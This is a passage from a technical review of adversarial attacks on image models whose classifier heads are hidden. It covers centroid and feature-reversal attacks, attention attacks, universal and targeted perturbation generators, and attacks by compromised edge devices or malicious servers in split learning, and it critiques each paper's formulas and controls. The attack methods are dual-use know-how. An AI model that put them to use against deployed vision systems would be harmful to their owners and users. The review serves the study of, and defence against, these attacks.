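Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, went back to small changes in real images. In their centroid attack, the attacker averages the features of labeled images from each class c to find the class's centre, μ_c, and then computes an image's distance to every centre, d_c = |f(x) − μ_c|. These distances replace the head's scores in the cross-entropy loss:

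L = −d_y + ln Σ_c exp(d_c).

The attack maximises L in the printed formula but minimises it in the description of the experiments. Minimising is correct, because the scores in L are distances, and the distance to a class is large when the image does not look like that class. Suppose there are two classes, and an image is at distance 2 from its own centre and 6 from the other. Its loss is ln(1 + e⁴), or 4.02. If an attack changes these distances to 5 and 4, so that the wrong centre is nearer, the loss falls to ln(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.31. Maximising L would instead move the image towards its own centre. The printed formula would be correct if the scores were negative distances.

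Abdelkader and colleagues call the attack "headless", but the class centres amount to a surrogate head. Choosing the nearest centre is the same as choosing the largest value of

−|f(x) − μ_c|² = 2μ_c·f(x) − |μ_c|² − |f(x)|².

The last term is the same for every class, so this is a linear head with weights 2μ_c and constants −|μ_c|². The attacker builds this head by averaging instead of training, but still needs labels.

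In the main test, the attacker had neither the victim's encoder nor its head. The surrogate and the victim were both ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 that differed in their random starting weights, so the attack had to transfer between two whole models. The baseline was PGD through the surrogate's own trained head. The figures are the victim's accuracy under 20-step attacks, averaged over five runs.

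| ε | Centroid attack | PGD through the surrogate's head |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 85.13% | 85.75% |
| 2/255 | 66.87% | 67.41% |
| 4/255 | 37.64% | 35.24% |
| 8/255 | 10.57% | 11.01% |

At 8/255, both attacks reduce the victim's accuracy to the level of random guessing among ten classes. The two attacks perform similarly at every budget. Single trials on other architectures gave similar results. At 8/255, the centroid attack was stronger on MobileNetV2 (26.35% victim accuracy against 29.91%) and slightly weaker on SENet-18 (23.74% against 22.39%). Class averages are evidently as useful as a trained surrogate head when the attacker has the victim's training data. The paper reports neither the victims' clean accuracy nor a noise control for this test.

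The label-blind attack better fits an attacker who has only a public encoder. Such an encoder often comes with the head from its original task. The attacker runs the clean image through the encoder and this head, notes which ImageNet class has, say, the second-highest score, and uses PGD to push the image towards that class. The image need not show anything from ImageNet. The attacker hopes that features that separate ImageNet classes also separate the victim's classes.

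Abdelkader and colleagues trained a new linear head for CIFAR-10 on a frozen ImageNet encoder. With a budget of 8/255 and 80 steps, the attack raised the victim's error from 22.10% to 66.19%. Gaussian noise "of the same magnitude" raised it to 44.38%, about half the increase. If neither the attack nor the noise corrected any wrong answers, the attack made 57% of the victim's correct answers wrong and the noise made 29% wrong. This victim is unusually fragile, perhaps because its owner had to enlarge tiny CIFAR-10 images to fit an encoder made for photographs. The borrowed head clearly helped the attack, but the full increase in error overstates its contribution by a factor of about two.

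It is also unclear which encoder the attacker had. The abstract describes the victim as a ResNet-18, but the experiment's description gives it as a ResNet-50 and then applies the attack to "the same pre-trained ResNet18 feature extractor". If the attacker and victim used the same network, the result measures how much a public encoder helps the attacker. If the attacker used a ResNet-18 against a ResNet-50, the result measures transfer between different encoders and probably understates how much an exact copy would help.

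Pushing the image towards ImageNet classes that already had high scores worked better than pushing it towards unlikely ones. The attacker's borrowed head therefore helps most when the target class requires a change that is easy to produce in the encoder's output.

These results are all for a victim with ten classes. Abdelkader and colleagues mention an earlier study by Prabhu and Whaley of nearly the same setting with two classes, which demonstrated no successful attack. Given the margin condition, one would expect an attack to fail with two classes.

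### Pushing features past their average

Later experiments moved to foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for reuse in many tasks. Most image encoders of this kind are vision transformers, which cut an image into small square patches and output a feature vector for each patch, plus one for the whole image, called the class token. A classifier head may need only the class token, while a segmentation head, which labels every region of the image, needs the patch vectors.

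Pulfer and colleagues attack these vectors without any head. The attacker first averages the features of a collection of unlabeled images to get a mean μ. They then run PGD on the image to minimise

cos(f(x′) − μ, f(x) − μ).

The lowest possible value is −1, where the new features are on exactly the opposite side of the mean. For a linear head this has a simple consequence. If f(x′) − μ = −s·(f(x) − μ) for some positive s, then for every class

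z_c(x′) − z_c(μ) = −s · (z_c(x) − z_c(μ)),

where z_c(μ) is the class's score for the average features. The class that the image favored most is now the one it favors least. A full reversal therefore gives a wrong answer under almost any linear head, as long as s isn't tiny and the classes have similar scores at the mean. The split-learning attack SLADV, which also lowers a cosine, has no such guarantee because it measures the angle from zero instead of from the mean.

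Centring the features made little difference in practice. On four encoders, accuracy under attack was 0.2% to 9.9% with centring and 0.4% to 10.4% without. Centring matters in principle because the features of many encoders share a large common part. If the mean is (10, 0) and an image has features (10, 1), reversing them about the mean gives (10, −1). Measured from zero, the cosine between the original and reversed features is 0.98, which an uncentred attack would count as almost no progress.

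Pulfer and colleagues limited the change to any pixel to 8/255 and the average distortion to 40 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.55/255. Changing every pixel by the full 8/255 would cause about three times as much distortion. The table gives results for DINOv2 ViT-S, a small public encoder, with frozen weights and heads for the PascalVOC images. Segmentation quality is the overlap between predicted and true regions.

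| What the attacker attacks | Classification accuracy | Segmentation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.3% | 81.4% |
| Patch features | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Class token | 7.9% | 19.2% |
| True classification head | 0.0% | 19.8% |
| True segmentation head | 40.6% | 9.2% |

An attacker with no head did nearly as well as one with the right head, and much better on classification than one with the victim's segmentation head. Pulfer and colleagues ran no random-noise control, but non-adversarial distortion can't explain the fall to 0.1% accuracy, because ordinary distortions barely affected the same victim. It kept 94.5% accuracy on blurred images and 95.8% on heavily compressed ones.

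The angle of the class token was a poor measure of damage. In a test of individual layers, attacking the class token itself brought its cosine to −0.8 and left 7.5% accuracy, while attacking the patches brought the cosine only to −0.3 but left 0.1% accuracy. The depth of the attack mattered more. Attacks on the class token in the sixth of the twelve layers left accuracy at 91.1%, while attacks in the third left 27.1%. Pulfer and colleagues have no explanation for why attacks on the middle layers are weaker.

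The attack depends on having the victim's encoder. Perturbations made on the iBOT encoder, at a larger root-mean-square change of 6.4/255, cut the accuracy of a classifier built on iBOT to 0.1% but left one built on DINOv2 at 85.5%. A more elaborate optimiser lowered the DINOv2 classifier's accuracy to 39.2%.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect as a change of encoder. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders on ImageNet and attacked them with perturbations made on the public originals. LoRA, a lightweight method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, gave little protection, with accuracy under attack at 10.4% to 15.6%. After full fine-tuning, it was 84.5% to 92.4%. Attacks through the original model's true head did little better, leaving accuracy at 75.7% to 92.0%. This was a severe test, since fine-tuning on ImageNet's more than one million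 training images can change an encoder substantially.

### Redirecting attention

A transformer computes each patch's new features as a weighted average over all patches. The weights form its attention matrix, and a large weight means that one patch strongly influences another. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) attacks the weights in the last layer. Its attention loss multiplies each clean weight by the corresponding weight for the perturbed image and adds up the products. Each row of the matrix must sum to 1, so minimising this loss moves weight from the patches that originally had the most to patches that had little.

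Silva and colleagues combine this with an embedding loss, the distance between the clean and the perturbed features. Their formulas minimise both losses, but the embedding loss must be maximised. The distance is already at its minimum, zero, for the clean image, so an attacker who minimised it would leave the image unchanged. Their text describes pushing the features away, and their results with the embedding loss alone would be impossible if they had minimised it.

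The better choice of loss depends on the task. On ImageNetV2 photographs, with a budget of 2/255, the embedding loss alone had a 97.9% success rate against the ViT-B/16 classifier, and the attention loss had 86.4%. PGD with the true head and labels reached 99.9%. The paper doesn't define the denominator of these rates. For depth estimation, which predicts the distance to each pixel, the attention loss did slightly more damage at 8/255. It raised the error of a DINOv2 ViT-S model from 0.49 to 1.50, compared with 1.44 for the embedding loss. An attack through the true depth head did more damage than either, raising the error to 2.60.

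According to Silva and colleagues, the pattern arises because a class label depends on the image as a whole, while depth and segmentation depend on the relations between its parts. Their combined loss gave the best or close to the best result on nearly every task.

The next table gives the two papers' results for tasks other than ordinary classification. Silva and colleagues' results use ε = 8/255 and their combined loss, and Pulfer and colleagues' results use the 40-decibel limit.

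| Task | Victim | Clean | Under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, overlap | DINOv2 ViT-S, ADE20K images | 42.0% | 0.8% | Silva and colleagues |
| Finding photographs of the same building, precision | DINOv2 ViT-S | 82.1% | 0.6% | Pulfer and colleagues |
| The same | DINOv2 ViT-G | 85.2% | 7.4% | Pulfer and colleagues |
| Classification by class names, accuracy | CLIP | 55.95% | 0.03% | Pulfer and colleagues |
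| Captioning, CIDEr score | PaliGemma | 131.4 | 16.4 | Pulfer and colleagues |
| Captioning, CIDEr score | BLIP-2 | 129.1 | 7.2 | Silva and colleagues |
| Yes/no questions, accuracy | PaliGemma | 95.9% | 76.0% | Pulfer and colleagues |
| Other open questions, accuracy | PaliGemma | 76.9% | 41.6% | Pulfer and colleagues |

CLIP maps images and text into the same feature space and picks the class name whose features best match the image's, so it has no trained classification head. PaliGemma and BLIP-2 pass the image features to a language model, which is a nonlinear head with billions of parameters. The CIDEr score measures how similar a caption is to human-written ones.

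The attacks carry over to heads far more complicated than the linear ones that the theorems cover. They appear weaker on yes/no questions because guessing gets about half of those right. The attack removed 43% of the victim's advantage over guessing on yes/no questions, about the same as the 46% it removed on open questions. A large language model's yes/no answers therefore weren't noticeably safer than its open ones, although a two-class linear head should be safer than one with more classes.

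### One perturbation for every image

The attacks so far compute a new perturbation for every image. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) looked for a universal perturbation, meaning a single one that can be added to any image. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a generator network to turn one fixed vector of random numbers into a perturbation δ. The attacker adds δ to unlabeled images, passes them through the public encoder and adjusts the generator to lower a loss with three parts.

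The adversarial part compares the features of each perturbed image with those of its clean version and of other clean images, and becomes smaller as the perturbed image resembles its own original less than it resembles the others. The quality part, |x′ − x|, keeps the perturbation small. The remaining part is

L_hfc = −|H(x′) − H(x)|,

where H is a filter that keeps only high-frequency content, meaning edges and fine texture. Zhou and colleagues include it because image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and because pushing features away without labels can leave an image inside its original class.

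If the high-frequency filter H is linear, as such filters usually are, H(x + δ) − H(x) equals H(δ). For a universal perturbation δ, the high-frequency term then depends on neither the image nor the encoder, so any information about the victim must come from the adversarial part. The high-frequency term only rewards strong fine-grained patterns. It has five times the weight of the quality term, so it should push δ to use most of its budget.

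Zhou and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 encoders trained with fourteen self-supervised methods, which learn features without labels. Each victim was one of these encoders, frozen, with a linear head for one of four tasks: CIFAR-10, STL-10 (photographs in ten classes), GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes) and 100 of ImageNet's classes. The perturbation budget was 10/255. The table averages the published results over the fourteen encoders pretrained on ImageNet.

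| Victim's task | Clean accuracy | Success with the task's own images | Success with CIFAR-10 images | Success with ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.8% | 80.1% | 80.1% | 84.8% |
| STL-10 | 64.0% | 54.2% | 56.7% | 64.3% |
| GTSRB | 93.3% | 74.2% | 71.9% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 48.2% | 78.8% | 73.6% | 78.8% |

The paper doesn't define its success rate precisely. It is probably the share of images whose predicted class changes, which is how Zhou and colleagues state the attacker's goal. It can't be the victim's error rate, because one rival attack scored 6.76% against a victim that misclassifies 37.5% of clean images.

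The paper describes the attacker's images as unrelated to both the encoder's training data and the victim's task, but this isn't true of several settings. When the attacker uses ImageNet images against a 100-class ImageNet task, the attacker's images, the encoder's training data and the victim's task all come from ImageNet. The settings that clearly fit the description are the attacks with CIFAR-10 images on the STL-10 and GTSRB victims, where success was 56.7% and 71.9%. On all three tasks other than ImageNet, ImageNet images worked better than the victim's own kind of images, so variety seems to matter more than a close match to the victim's data. ImageNet pretraining doesn't fully explain this result, because on encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10 with STL-10 heads, ImageNet images still gave an average success of 67.2%, compared with 52.6% for CIFAR-10 images.

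Zhou and colleagues ran no random-noise control, which is a serious gap for a loss that rewards strong texture. Their comparison with other universal perturbations partly fills it. They gave the other methods the encoder's original head, which made them surrogate-head attacks. On six of the ImageNet encoders with STL-10 heads, AdvEncoder succeeded on 53% to 62% of images, compared with 42% to 49% for the classic universal perturbation method and 7% to 26% for the weakest method. So being universal isn't enough to make a perturbation cause many errors, and using the features directly worked at least as well as using a surrogate head.

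The generator can also produce a patch, a small square with no limit on its pixel values, which replaces 3% of the image in the bottom right corner. Against the ImageNet encoders, patches trained on CIFAR-10 images changed the answer for 89.9% of images on CIFAR-10 and 98.7% on 100-class ImageNet. Rates of about 90% and 99% would be expected if the patch sent every image to the same class, since a tenth of CIFAR-10 images and a hundredth of the ImageNet images would already be in that class. In a plot of the features for AdvEncoder's perturbations, the attacked images form one cluster away from all the normal ones, which is consistent with this explanation.

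### Aiming without a head

If an attacker can gather all images in one place in feature space, they can try to choose the place. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, from May 2026, does this with its threat image, which plays the same part as the guide image of 2018. The attacker trains a generator on unlabeled images to minimise

2 · |f(x′) − f(x_t)| + |x′ − x|,

where x_t is the threat image. Unlike AdvEncoder's generator, this one takes the image as its input and produces a different perturbation for each. Once trained, it needs no further optimisation for new images.

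The paper presents the method as the first targeted attack on pretrained encoders. Wang and colleagues had already imitated the features of a chosen image in 2018, so the new parts are the generator and the systematic testing on tasks the attacker doesn't know.

A hit is an attacked image that the victim puts in the same class as the threat image. Hits are reported as a share of all attacked images. On a balanced ten-class task, about 10% of images would be hits without any attack. The table shows averages over ten ResNet-18 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10. ANIMALS10 is a collection of animal photographs.

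| Attacker's images | Hits on CIFAR-10 | Hits on STL-10 | Hits on ANIMALS10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL-10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

Hit rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the encoder. When the attacker used CIFAR-10 images against ANIMALS10 victims, they ranged from 21.2% to 98.3%. On CLIP, a much larger encoder, they ranged from 67.7% to 100% over nine combinations of the attacker's images and the victim's task. The paper gives no numerical ε, so a fair comparison with attacks at 8/255 or 10/255 isn't possible. It does report that raising the weight on the feature distance from 2 to 5 makes the perturbations noticeable.

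Two of its comparisons show why a targeted attack is harder than causing any error. Replacing the generator with one universal perturbation cut the average hit rate on ANIMALS10 from 99.97% to 9.13%, which is no better than no attack. A single fixed change can disrupt many images, but it can't move different images to the same point in feature space. Replacing ordinary distance with cosine gave hit rates from 0% to 100%, depending on the encoder. Cosine compares only direction, so an image can match the threat image's direction and still be far from it.

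The attack mostly still worked after fine-tuning. When owners retrained the whole encoder on STL-10, average hit rates stayed above 99% on five of six encoders and were 84.3% on the sixth. Zhou and colleagues also report that AdvEncoder works after full fine-tuning, whereas Pulfer and colleagues' attack failed. However, STL-10 has only 5,000 labeled training images, and the 2026 paper attributes its attack's success to the encoder's weights having hardly changed. How much the owner changes the encoder probably matters more than whether they fine-tune it, although differences in budget may also contribute to the different results.

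The victim's head still determines the class of the threat image. With threat images of an elephant, a butterfly and a spider, the attack scored 88%, 85% and 98% on CIFAR-10, which has no class for any of these animals. The victim assigned each threat image to some class, and mostly assigned the attacked images to the same one. An attacker who wants a particular class must therefore know that the victim has it and find an image that the victim assigns to it. A clear photograph will usually do for an everyday category such as dogs, but finding an image for a clinic's private diagnostic category may require the labels that the owner keeps hidden.

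## Experiments on models split between two parties

In the tests on public encoders, the attacker could download everything except the head. When two parties run one model together, an attacker may hold only the first few layers, only the middle ones, or an encoder that receives half of every input, so the hidden part is much larger than one linear layer. But some of these attackers take part in the training, which gives them information they couldn't get by downloading an encoder.

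### Who holds what

Split inference divides a trained model between an edge device, such as a traffic camera, and a cloud server. The device runs the early layers and sends their output to the server, which runs the rest. Rossolini, Baldi and colleagues (2024) write this as f(x) = f_cloud(f_edge(x)) in *Edge-Only Universal Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Learning*. Their attacker has broken into the device and can therefore read f_edge and compute gradients through it. The attacker never learns the model's prediction, because the server doesn't send it back to the device.

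Split learning divides the training as well. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions. In the plain version, a client runs the first layers on its own data and sends the features to a server. The server, which must have the labels, runs the remaining layers, compares the output with the label and returns the gradient of the loss with respect to the features. The client uses this gradient to update its layers.

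In U-shaped split learning, the client keeps the first and last layers and the server runs only the middle ones. The client sends features to the server and receives features back, and the server doesn't see the images, labels or predictions. In no-label split learning, the client also keeps the labels, but the server runs every layer after the first few. The server therefore has the head even though it doesn't see the labels.

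In vertical federated learning, a model is split between parties that hold different facts about the same customers, such as a bank and a retailer. The name comes from picturing the data as a table with one row per customer. A vertical cut gives each party different columns, while a horizontal cut would give each party different customers. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the bank the task party and the retailer the data party. A coordinator joins the features from their two encoders and passes them to the task party's head, known as the top model.

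| Arrangement | Attacker | Holds | Lacks | Receives during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split inference | Intruder on the edge device | Early layers | Later layers, answers | Nothing |
| U-shaped split learning | Server | Middle layers | First and last layers, images, labels | Clients' features and loss gradients |
| Vertical federated learning | Data party | Its own encoder and part of every input | Head, labels, the other party's encoder and inputs | Loss gradients |

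The last column matters because an attacker with a public encoder lacks exactly one thing, the vector g that records how the loss responds to each feature. In U-shaped split learning, the clients send this vector to the server for every training image. In vertical federated learning, the data party receives its own share of it for every customer. For a linear head and cross-entropy loss, it equals

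g = Σ p_c · (w_c − w_y),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. These are the same weight differences that appear in the margin condition, so a participant who saved gradients from the end of training could work out which few directions in feature space affect the answer. The head changes during training, so early gradients would be a poor guide.

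### Attacking from the first layers

Rossolini and colleagues' intruder arrives after training and has no such gradients. To make a universal perturbation, the intruder chooses a class, such as tench (a freshwater fish), and collects 50 images of it and 1,000 images of other things. The other images need no labels beyond "not tench".

The attacker then selects up to four layers, at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth of the network's backbone, depending on how much of the backbone the device holds. For each selected layer l, they train a two-class surrogate head q_l, a small classifier that takes the layer's features as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means tench. Each classifier consists of one convolutional block, an averaging step and two fully connected layers.

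Next, the attacker takes another 1,000 images and looks for a single δ that makes every classifier answer "tench" on all of them:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(Σ_x Σ_l ∇q_l / |∇q_l|)).

Here ∇q_l is the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to δ, and clipping keeps every entry of δ within the budget ε. The step size α is 2/255. With batches of 100 images and at most 20 passes over the data, the attacker takes at most 200 steps.

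Rossolini and colleagues divide each gradient by its length to give every layer equal weight. This should also balance the influence of different images. If q is the output of a logistic function applied to a score s, then ∇q = q(1 − q)·∇s. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 for an image with q = 0.5, but only about 0.01 for one with q = 0.01, which the classifier rates as almost certainly not a tench. Without normalisation, the images furthest from the attacker's goal would therefore have little influence on δ.

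The next table shows the accuracy of ResNet50 on 5,000 test images with ε = 10/255 and tench as the target class. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Gradients normalised | Layers used | 1/4 known | 2/4 known | 3/4 known | 4/4 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Deepest known | 37.01% | 30.21% | 35.33% | 25.92% |
| Yes | Deepest known | 33.13% | 23.42% | 34.43% | 26.66% |
| No | All known | 37.01% | 36.29% | 31.11% | 24.52% |
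| Yes | All known | 33.13% | 28.96% | 29.68% | 22.42% |

At a quarter depth only one selected layer is known, so using "all" layers does not change the values. Normalisation still lowers accuracy by almost four points. With only one layer, this drop can't come from balancing layers, which supports the explanation about images.

ResNet50 with public ImageNet weights usually classifies between 76% and 81% of validation images correctly. If the attacked model does too, the full method makes a little under 60% of its correct answers wrong when the attacker knows the first quarter of the network, and somewhat over 70% when the attacker knows the whole backbone. In the second case, only the final linear layer is hidden, so the problem is the same as in the earlier hidden-head experiments, but with a different surrogate. MobileNetV2, a small network built for phones, is more fragile. The full method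 reduces its accuracy to 12.25%, 15.29%, 14.33% and 10.25% as the known depth grows.

Knowing more layers does not always help the attacker. On ResNet50, the best result at half depth is 23.42%, from normalised gradients at a single layer. That beats the full method at half depth and every version at three quarters, so an attacker who held three quarters of the model would have done better using only the first half. But the attacker never sees the model's predictions, and so couldn't have known this. A fair estimate of the threat should therefore use one version fixed in advance, not the best result at each depth. On MobileNetV2, the full method was at least as good as the others at every depth.

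The tests also use a single budget, and this table covers a single class. Rossolini and colleagues tried five randomly chosen classes in their main comparison. Attacks using warthog and crab were noticeably weaker, especially when the attacker knew only part of the model. The researchers link this to earlier findings that some classes occupy unusually large regions of a classifier's input space, which makes it easy to push images into them. An attacker who wants errors of any kind would like to choose such a class, but again can't measure which classes these are.

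The ordinary universal attack, which uses full knowledge of the model, is the natural upper limit. On MobileNetV2 and VGG16, perturbations made from the first layers alone came close to it. On ResNet50 and the larger Wide-ResNet101, the gap was wider but mostly closed as the known part of the model grew. All entries in the table use the same budget, so the 14.6-point difference between the weakest and the strongest must come from the method and the attacker's knowledge. The main experiments include no random-noise control, however, so the table can't show how much of the remaining damage noise would also have caused.

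### Errors without aim

Rossolini and colleagues measured how often the victim model predicted the class the attacker had chosen. It almost never did when the perturbations were made at shallow layers of the backbone. The rate was higher only for perturbations made at the last layers, and it rose further when the attacker used the true head.

In a projection of ResNet50's features, a perturbation made at a quarter of the depth moves an image towards the chosen class in that layer's features. At three quarters or full depth, the features of the same perturbed image are no longer near the class. The early classifier uses some pattern of colour and texture to separate tench from other images in the attacker's collection. The later layers may not rely on the same pattern, or may respond to it differently when it appears in a picture of a car.

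Under attack, however, the model assigned a large share of the images to a few classes, even when the attacker knew only the first layers. These were mostly not the attacker's chosen class. On clean images, the most frequent answer appeared only about ten times among the 5,000, as expected with five images per class. The perturbation apparently acts as a strong pattern that the later layers classify as a particular object. AdvEncoder's universal patches, which seemed to drive all images to one class, may work the same way. The shallow perturbations also consist mainly of fine, high-frequency texture, which AdvEncoder's loss explicitly rewards.

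An attacker who doesn't care which error occurs may not need the classifiers. In a later revision of their paper, Rossolini and colleagues add an untargeted version that only moves the features away from their clean values. They report that it is often nearly as effective as universal attacks made with the whole model.

The threat model requires the attacker to have a small set of images that differ from the training set, and the experiments draw all of them from ImageNet's validation set. These images are new, but they come from the same source as the victim's training data, with the same classes and the same style of photograph. Someone who takes a camera off a wall would have pictures of only one street, so the result applies to an attacker with much better data.

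The 50 tench images also overlap slightly with the test images. They are all the tench images in the validation set, which has 50 images per class, so a class-balanced test set of 5,000 images must include five of them. Those five can change the accuracies by at most 0.1 percentage points. The overlap would matter only for a test on tench images alone.

Rossolini and colleagues describe their work as the first adversarial attack on split inference that uses only the edge part of the model. The guide-image attack of 2018 had already used only the first k layers of a victim model, but it did so for transfer learning and computed a new perturbation for every image. A fixed perturbation suits a compromised device better, because adding it to a frame takes almost no computation.

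### A server that holds only the middle

SLADV, the attack whose theory was discussed above, assumes a harder setting, in which the attacker is the server in U-shaped split learning. The attacker knows that the task involves images, but not what the classes are, and knows neither the weights nor the architecture of the clients' layers. When training ends, the server gives its layers to the clients, who assemble the full model and use it, for example for medical diagnosis. An accomplice of the server then submits altered images, perhaps to obtain an insurance payment.

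To compute gradients with respect to pixels, the server needs input layers in front of its own layers. Fan and colleagues therefore train shadow input layers f₁′ while the clients train the real ones, f₁.

1. The clients pass some of their images x through f₁ and send the features to the server.
2. The server passes the features through the middle layers and returns the result, and the clients compute the loss and send back its gradient.
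3. The server draws images x′ from its own unlabeled collection and computes the distance between f₁′(x′) and f₁(x).
4. It updates the shadow layers to reduce this distance.
5. It returns to the clients the true gradient plus λ times the gradient of the distance, so that the clients' layers also move towards the shadow layers.

Fan and colleagues decide against training a similar shadow head for the server, because the server has no labels for its own images. Even with labels, those images might show different things from the clients', and a head for the wrong classes could make the whole surrogate less like the victim. They instead use a feature attack, which changes the pixels to lower the cosine similarity between the middle layers' outputs for the clean and perturbed images.

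*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) reports another difficulty with shadow heads. In this attack, the server tries to recover the clients' images and labels rather than cause errors. It trains shadow input layers and a shadow head on its own labeled images, but the shadow head is expressive enough to fit those images without learning to behave like the clients' head. The attack therefore gives some of the training images random wrong labels, which makes them harder to memorise.

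Neither reason for dropping the head takes into account what the server sees in training, which is the clients' features after the middle layers and the gradient of the loss for each of them. For a linear head, the gradient g contains −w_y with a total weight of 1 − p_y, so images of the same class tend to have similar gradients. Shabbir and colleagues describe several attacks that recover labels by comparing gradients. A server that did this could train a surrogate head on the clients' features without collecting any labeled images. The formula for g applies to Fan and colleagues' main tests, where the hidden head is one fully connected layer, so SLADV's results may understate what such a server could do.

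### SLADV's results

Ten clients shared 40,000 training images from CIFAR-10. The clients held the first two layers and the last layer of the victim, a ResNet-18, and the server held the other 15. The shadow input had two convolutional layers, and the weight λ was 1. Fan and colleagues measured the drop in the victim's accuracy, in percentage points, for several collections of server images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

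| Source of the server's images | 128 images | 256 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 14.07 | 27.86 | 29.19 | 29.60 | 27.84 | 28.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.31 | 29.43 | 31.42 | 31.65 | 29.86 | 30.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.31 | 30.31 | 30.99 | 33.21 | 35.22 | 34.29 |
| TinyImageNet | 15.47 | 25.16 | 27.38 | 28.31 | 34.77 | 33.15 |

The largest gain comes between 128 and 256 images. After that, using 32 times as many images adds less than one point for SVHN and CIFAR-10, four for CIFAR-100 and eight for TinyImageNet. The source of the images matters little. CIFAR-100 worked better than CIFAR-10, the same kind of data as the victim's, in five of the six columns, and even pictures of house numbers did nearly as well. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the early layers, which detect edges and colours that most photographs share.

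The average drop was 27.37 points for EfficientNet, 38.45 for DenseNet and 39.04 for MobileNet, compared with 31.92 for ResNet-18. The attack weakened when the clients kept more of the early layers. Over four increasing depths, the drop shrank from 29.86 to 15.89 points with CIFAR-10 images and from 35.22 to 27.47 with CIFAR-100 images. Deeper shadow layers increased the drop again by about three points in each case.

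Two older transfer attacks did worse than SLADV. Fan and colleagues gave each a complete substitute model, trained on 1,024 to 4,096 labeled CIFAR-10 images, and measured drops of 19.15 to 25.43 points, compared with 29.86 to 31.65 for SLADV. But they ran the older attacks with the settings from the original papers and do not say whether the budgets were equal.

SLADV's budget is 0.3, on a scale the paper doesn't state. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is 76.5/255, nearly ten times the usual 8/255 for such images. If the budget applies after the common step of dividing each colour channel by its standard deviation, it is roughly 19/255. Fan and colleagues ran no random-noise control, and at either size noise alone could cause a good part of a 30-point drop.

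### Matching images that do not match

The distance in step 3 compares the shadow layers' output for one image with the real layers' output for an unrelated image, which makes the training objective very odd.

Suppose the clients' layers stay fixed, and let m be the average of f₁(x) over the clients' images. Since x and x′ are independent, the expected squared distance splits into two parts:

E|f₁′(x′) − f₁(x)|² = E|f₁′(x′) − m|² + E|f₁(x) − m|².

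The server can't change the second part. The first part is zero when the shadow layers output m for every image, so the best possible shadow layers are constant. Their gradient with respect to the pixels is zero, so an attack through them can't begin. Using the plain distance instead of its square changes the value of the constant but not the conclusion.

A perfect copy of the clients' layers scores worse than a constant output. For example, if a feature is 0 for half of all images and 2 for the other half, a constant output of 1 is always at a squared distance of 1. An exact copy of the feature, applied to an unrelated image from the same source, matches half the time and is at a squared distance of 4 the other half, for an average of 2. The server's training would therefore move an exact copy away from the clients' actual layers.

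The victim's accuracy did fall, so something must keep the method from failing. Possibly training never gets near the constant. The shadow layers start from random weights, and their skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, which makes the image harder to suppress. Even random filters pass on edges and colours, and the 15 layers behind them are the victim's real ones. The surrogate might then work because of the layers the server was given rather than those it trained. A test with untrained shadow layers would show whether this is so, but Fan and colleagues did not run one.

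*Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* uses a sounder objective. As Shabbir and colleagues describe it, a second network learns to tell the clients' real features from the shadow layers' output, and the shadow layers learn to produce output that it can't distinguish from the real features. This matches the two sets of features as a whole rather than image by image. A constant output would fail at once, because the real features vary. The two distributions can match even when the shadow layers make mistakes, such as swapping two kinds of image, so the labels on the server's own images help tie each image to the right features.

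Fan and colleagues say that SLADV's second stage starts with a perturbation of zero and takes a single step. At zero, the clean and perturbed features are identical, so their cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1 and its gradient is zero. The attack as written would therefore leave every image unchanged. The experiments must have differed from the description, perhaps by starting from a random point or using the dot product without dividing by the lengths. If the code instead took the sign of a gradient that was zero except for rounding errors, it would have pushed the features in a more or less random direction.

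### What the altered gradients do

The other thing that might make the attack work is step 5, in which the server tampers with the clients' training. With λ = 0, the clients receive the true gradients and the server only observes. The table compares λ = 0 with λ = 1 when the server has 4,096 images.

| Server's images | Clean accuracy, λ = 0 | Drop, λ = 0 | Clean accuracy, λ = 1 | Drop, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
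| SVHN | 81.47% | 10.87 points | 78.45% | 27.84 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.25% | 12.58 points | 78.12% | 29.86 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.36% | 15.15 points | 78.23% | 35.22 points |
| TinyImageNet | 80.47% | 14.79 points | 78.01% | 34.77 points |

Assuming the attack corrected no wrong answers, it turned 13% to 19% of the victim's correct answers wrong when the server only observed, and 35% to 45% when the server tampered. More than half of the effect with tampering therefore depends on changing the victim. At λ = 100, the accuracy drops reached 29.51 to 41.58 points, and clean accuracy fell to between 75.33% and 77.34%.

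Fan and colleagues read the difference as evidence that the shadow layers and the real ones had become more alike. But the tampering could also have made the victim easier to attack in general. The extra gradient, averaged over the server's images, pulls every client feature towards the same point, the average output of the shadow layers. This brings the features of different images closer together, so a smaller disturbance may be enough to confuse them. Attacking both victims with random noise or with PGD on the full model would help separate the two explanations. If the λ = 1 victim also lost much more accuracy under those attacks, the similarity between the shadow and real layers would explain little of the difference.

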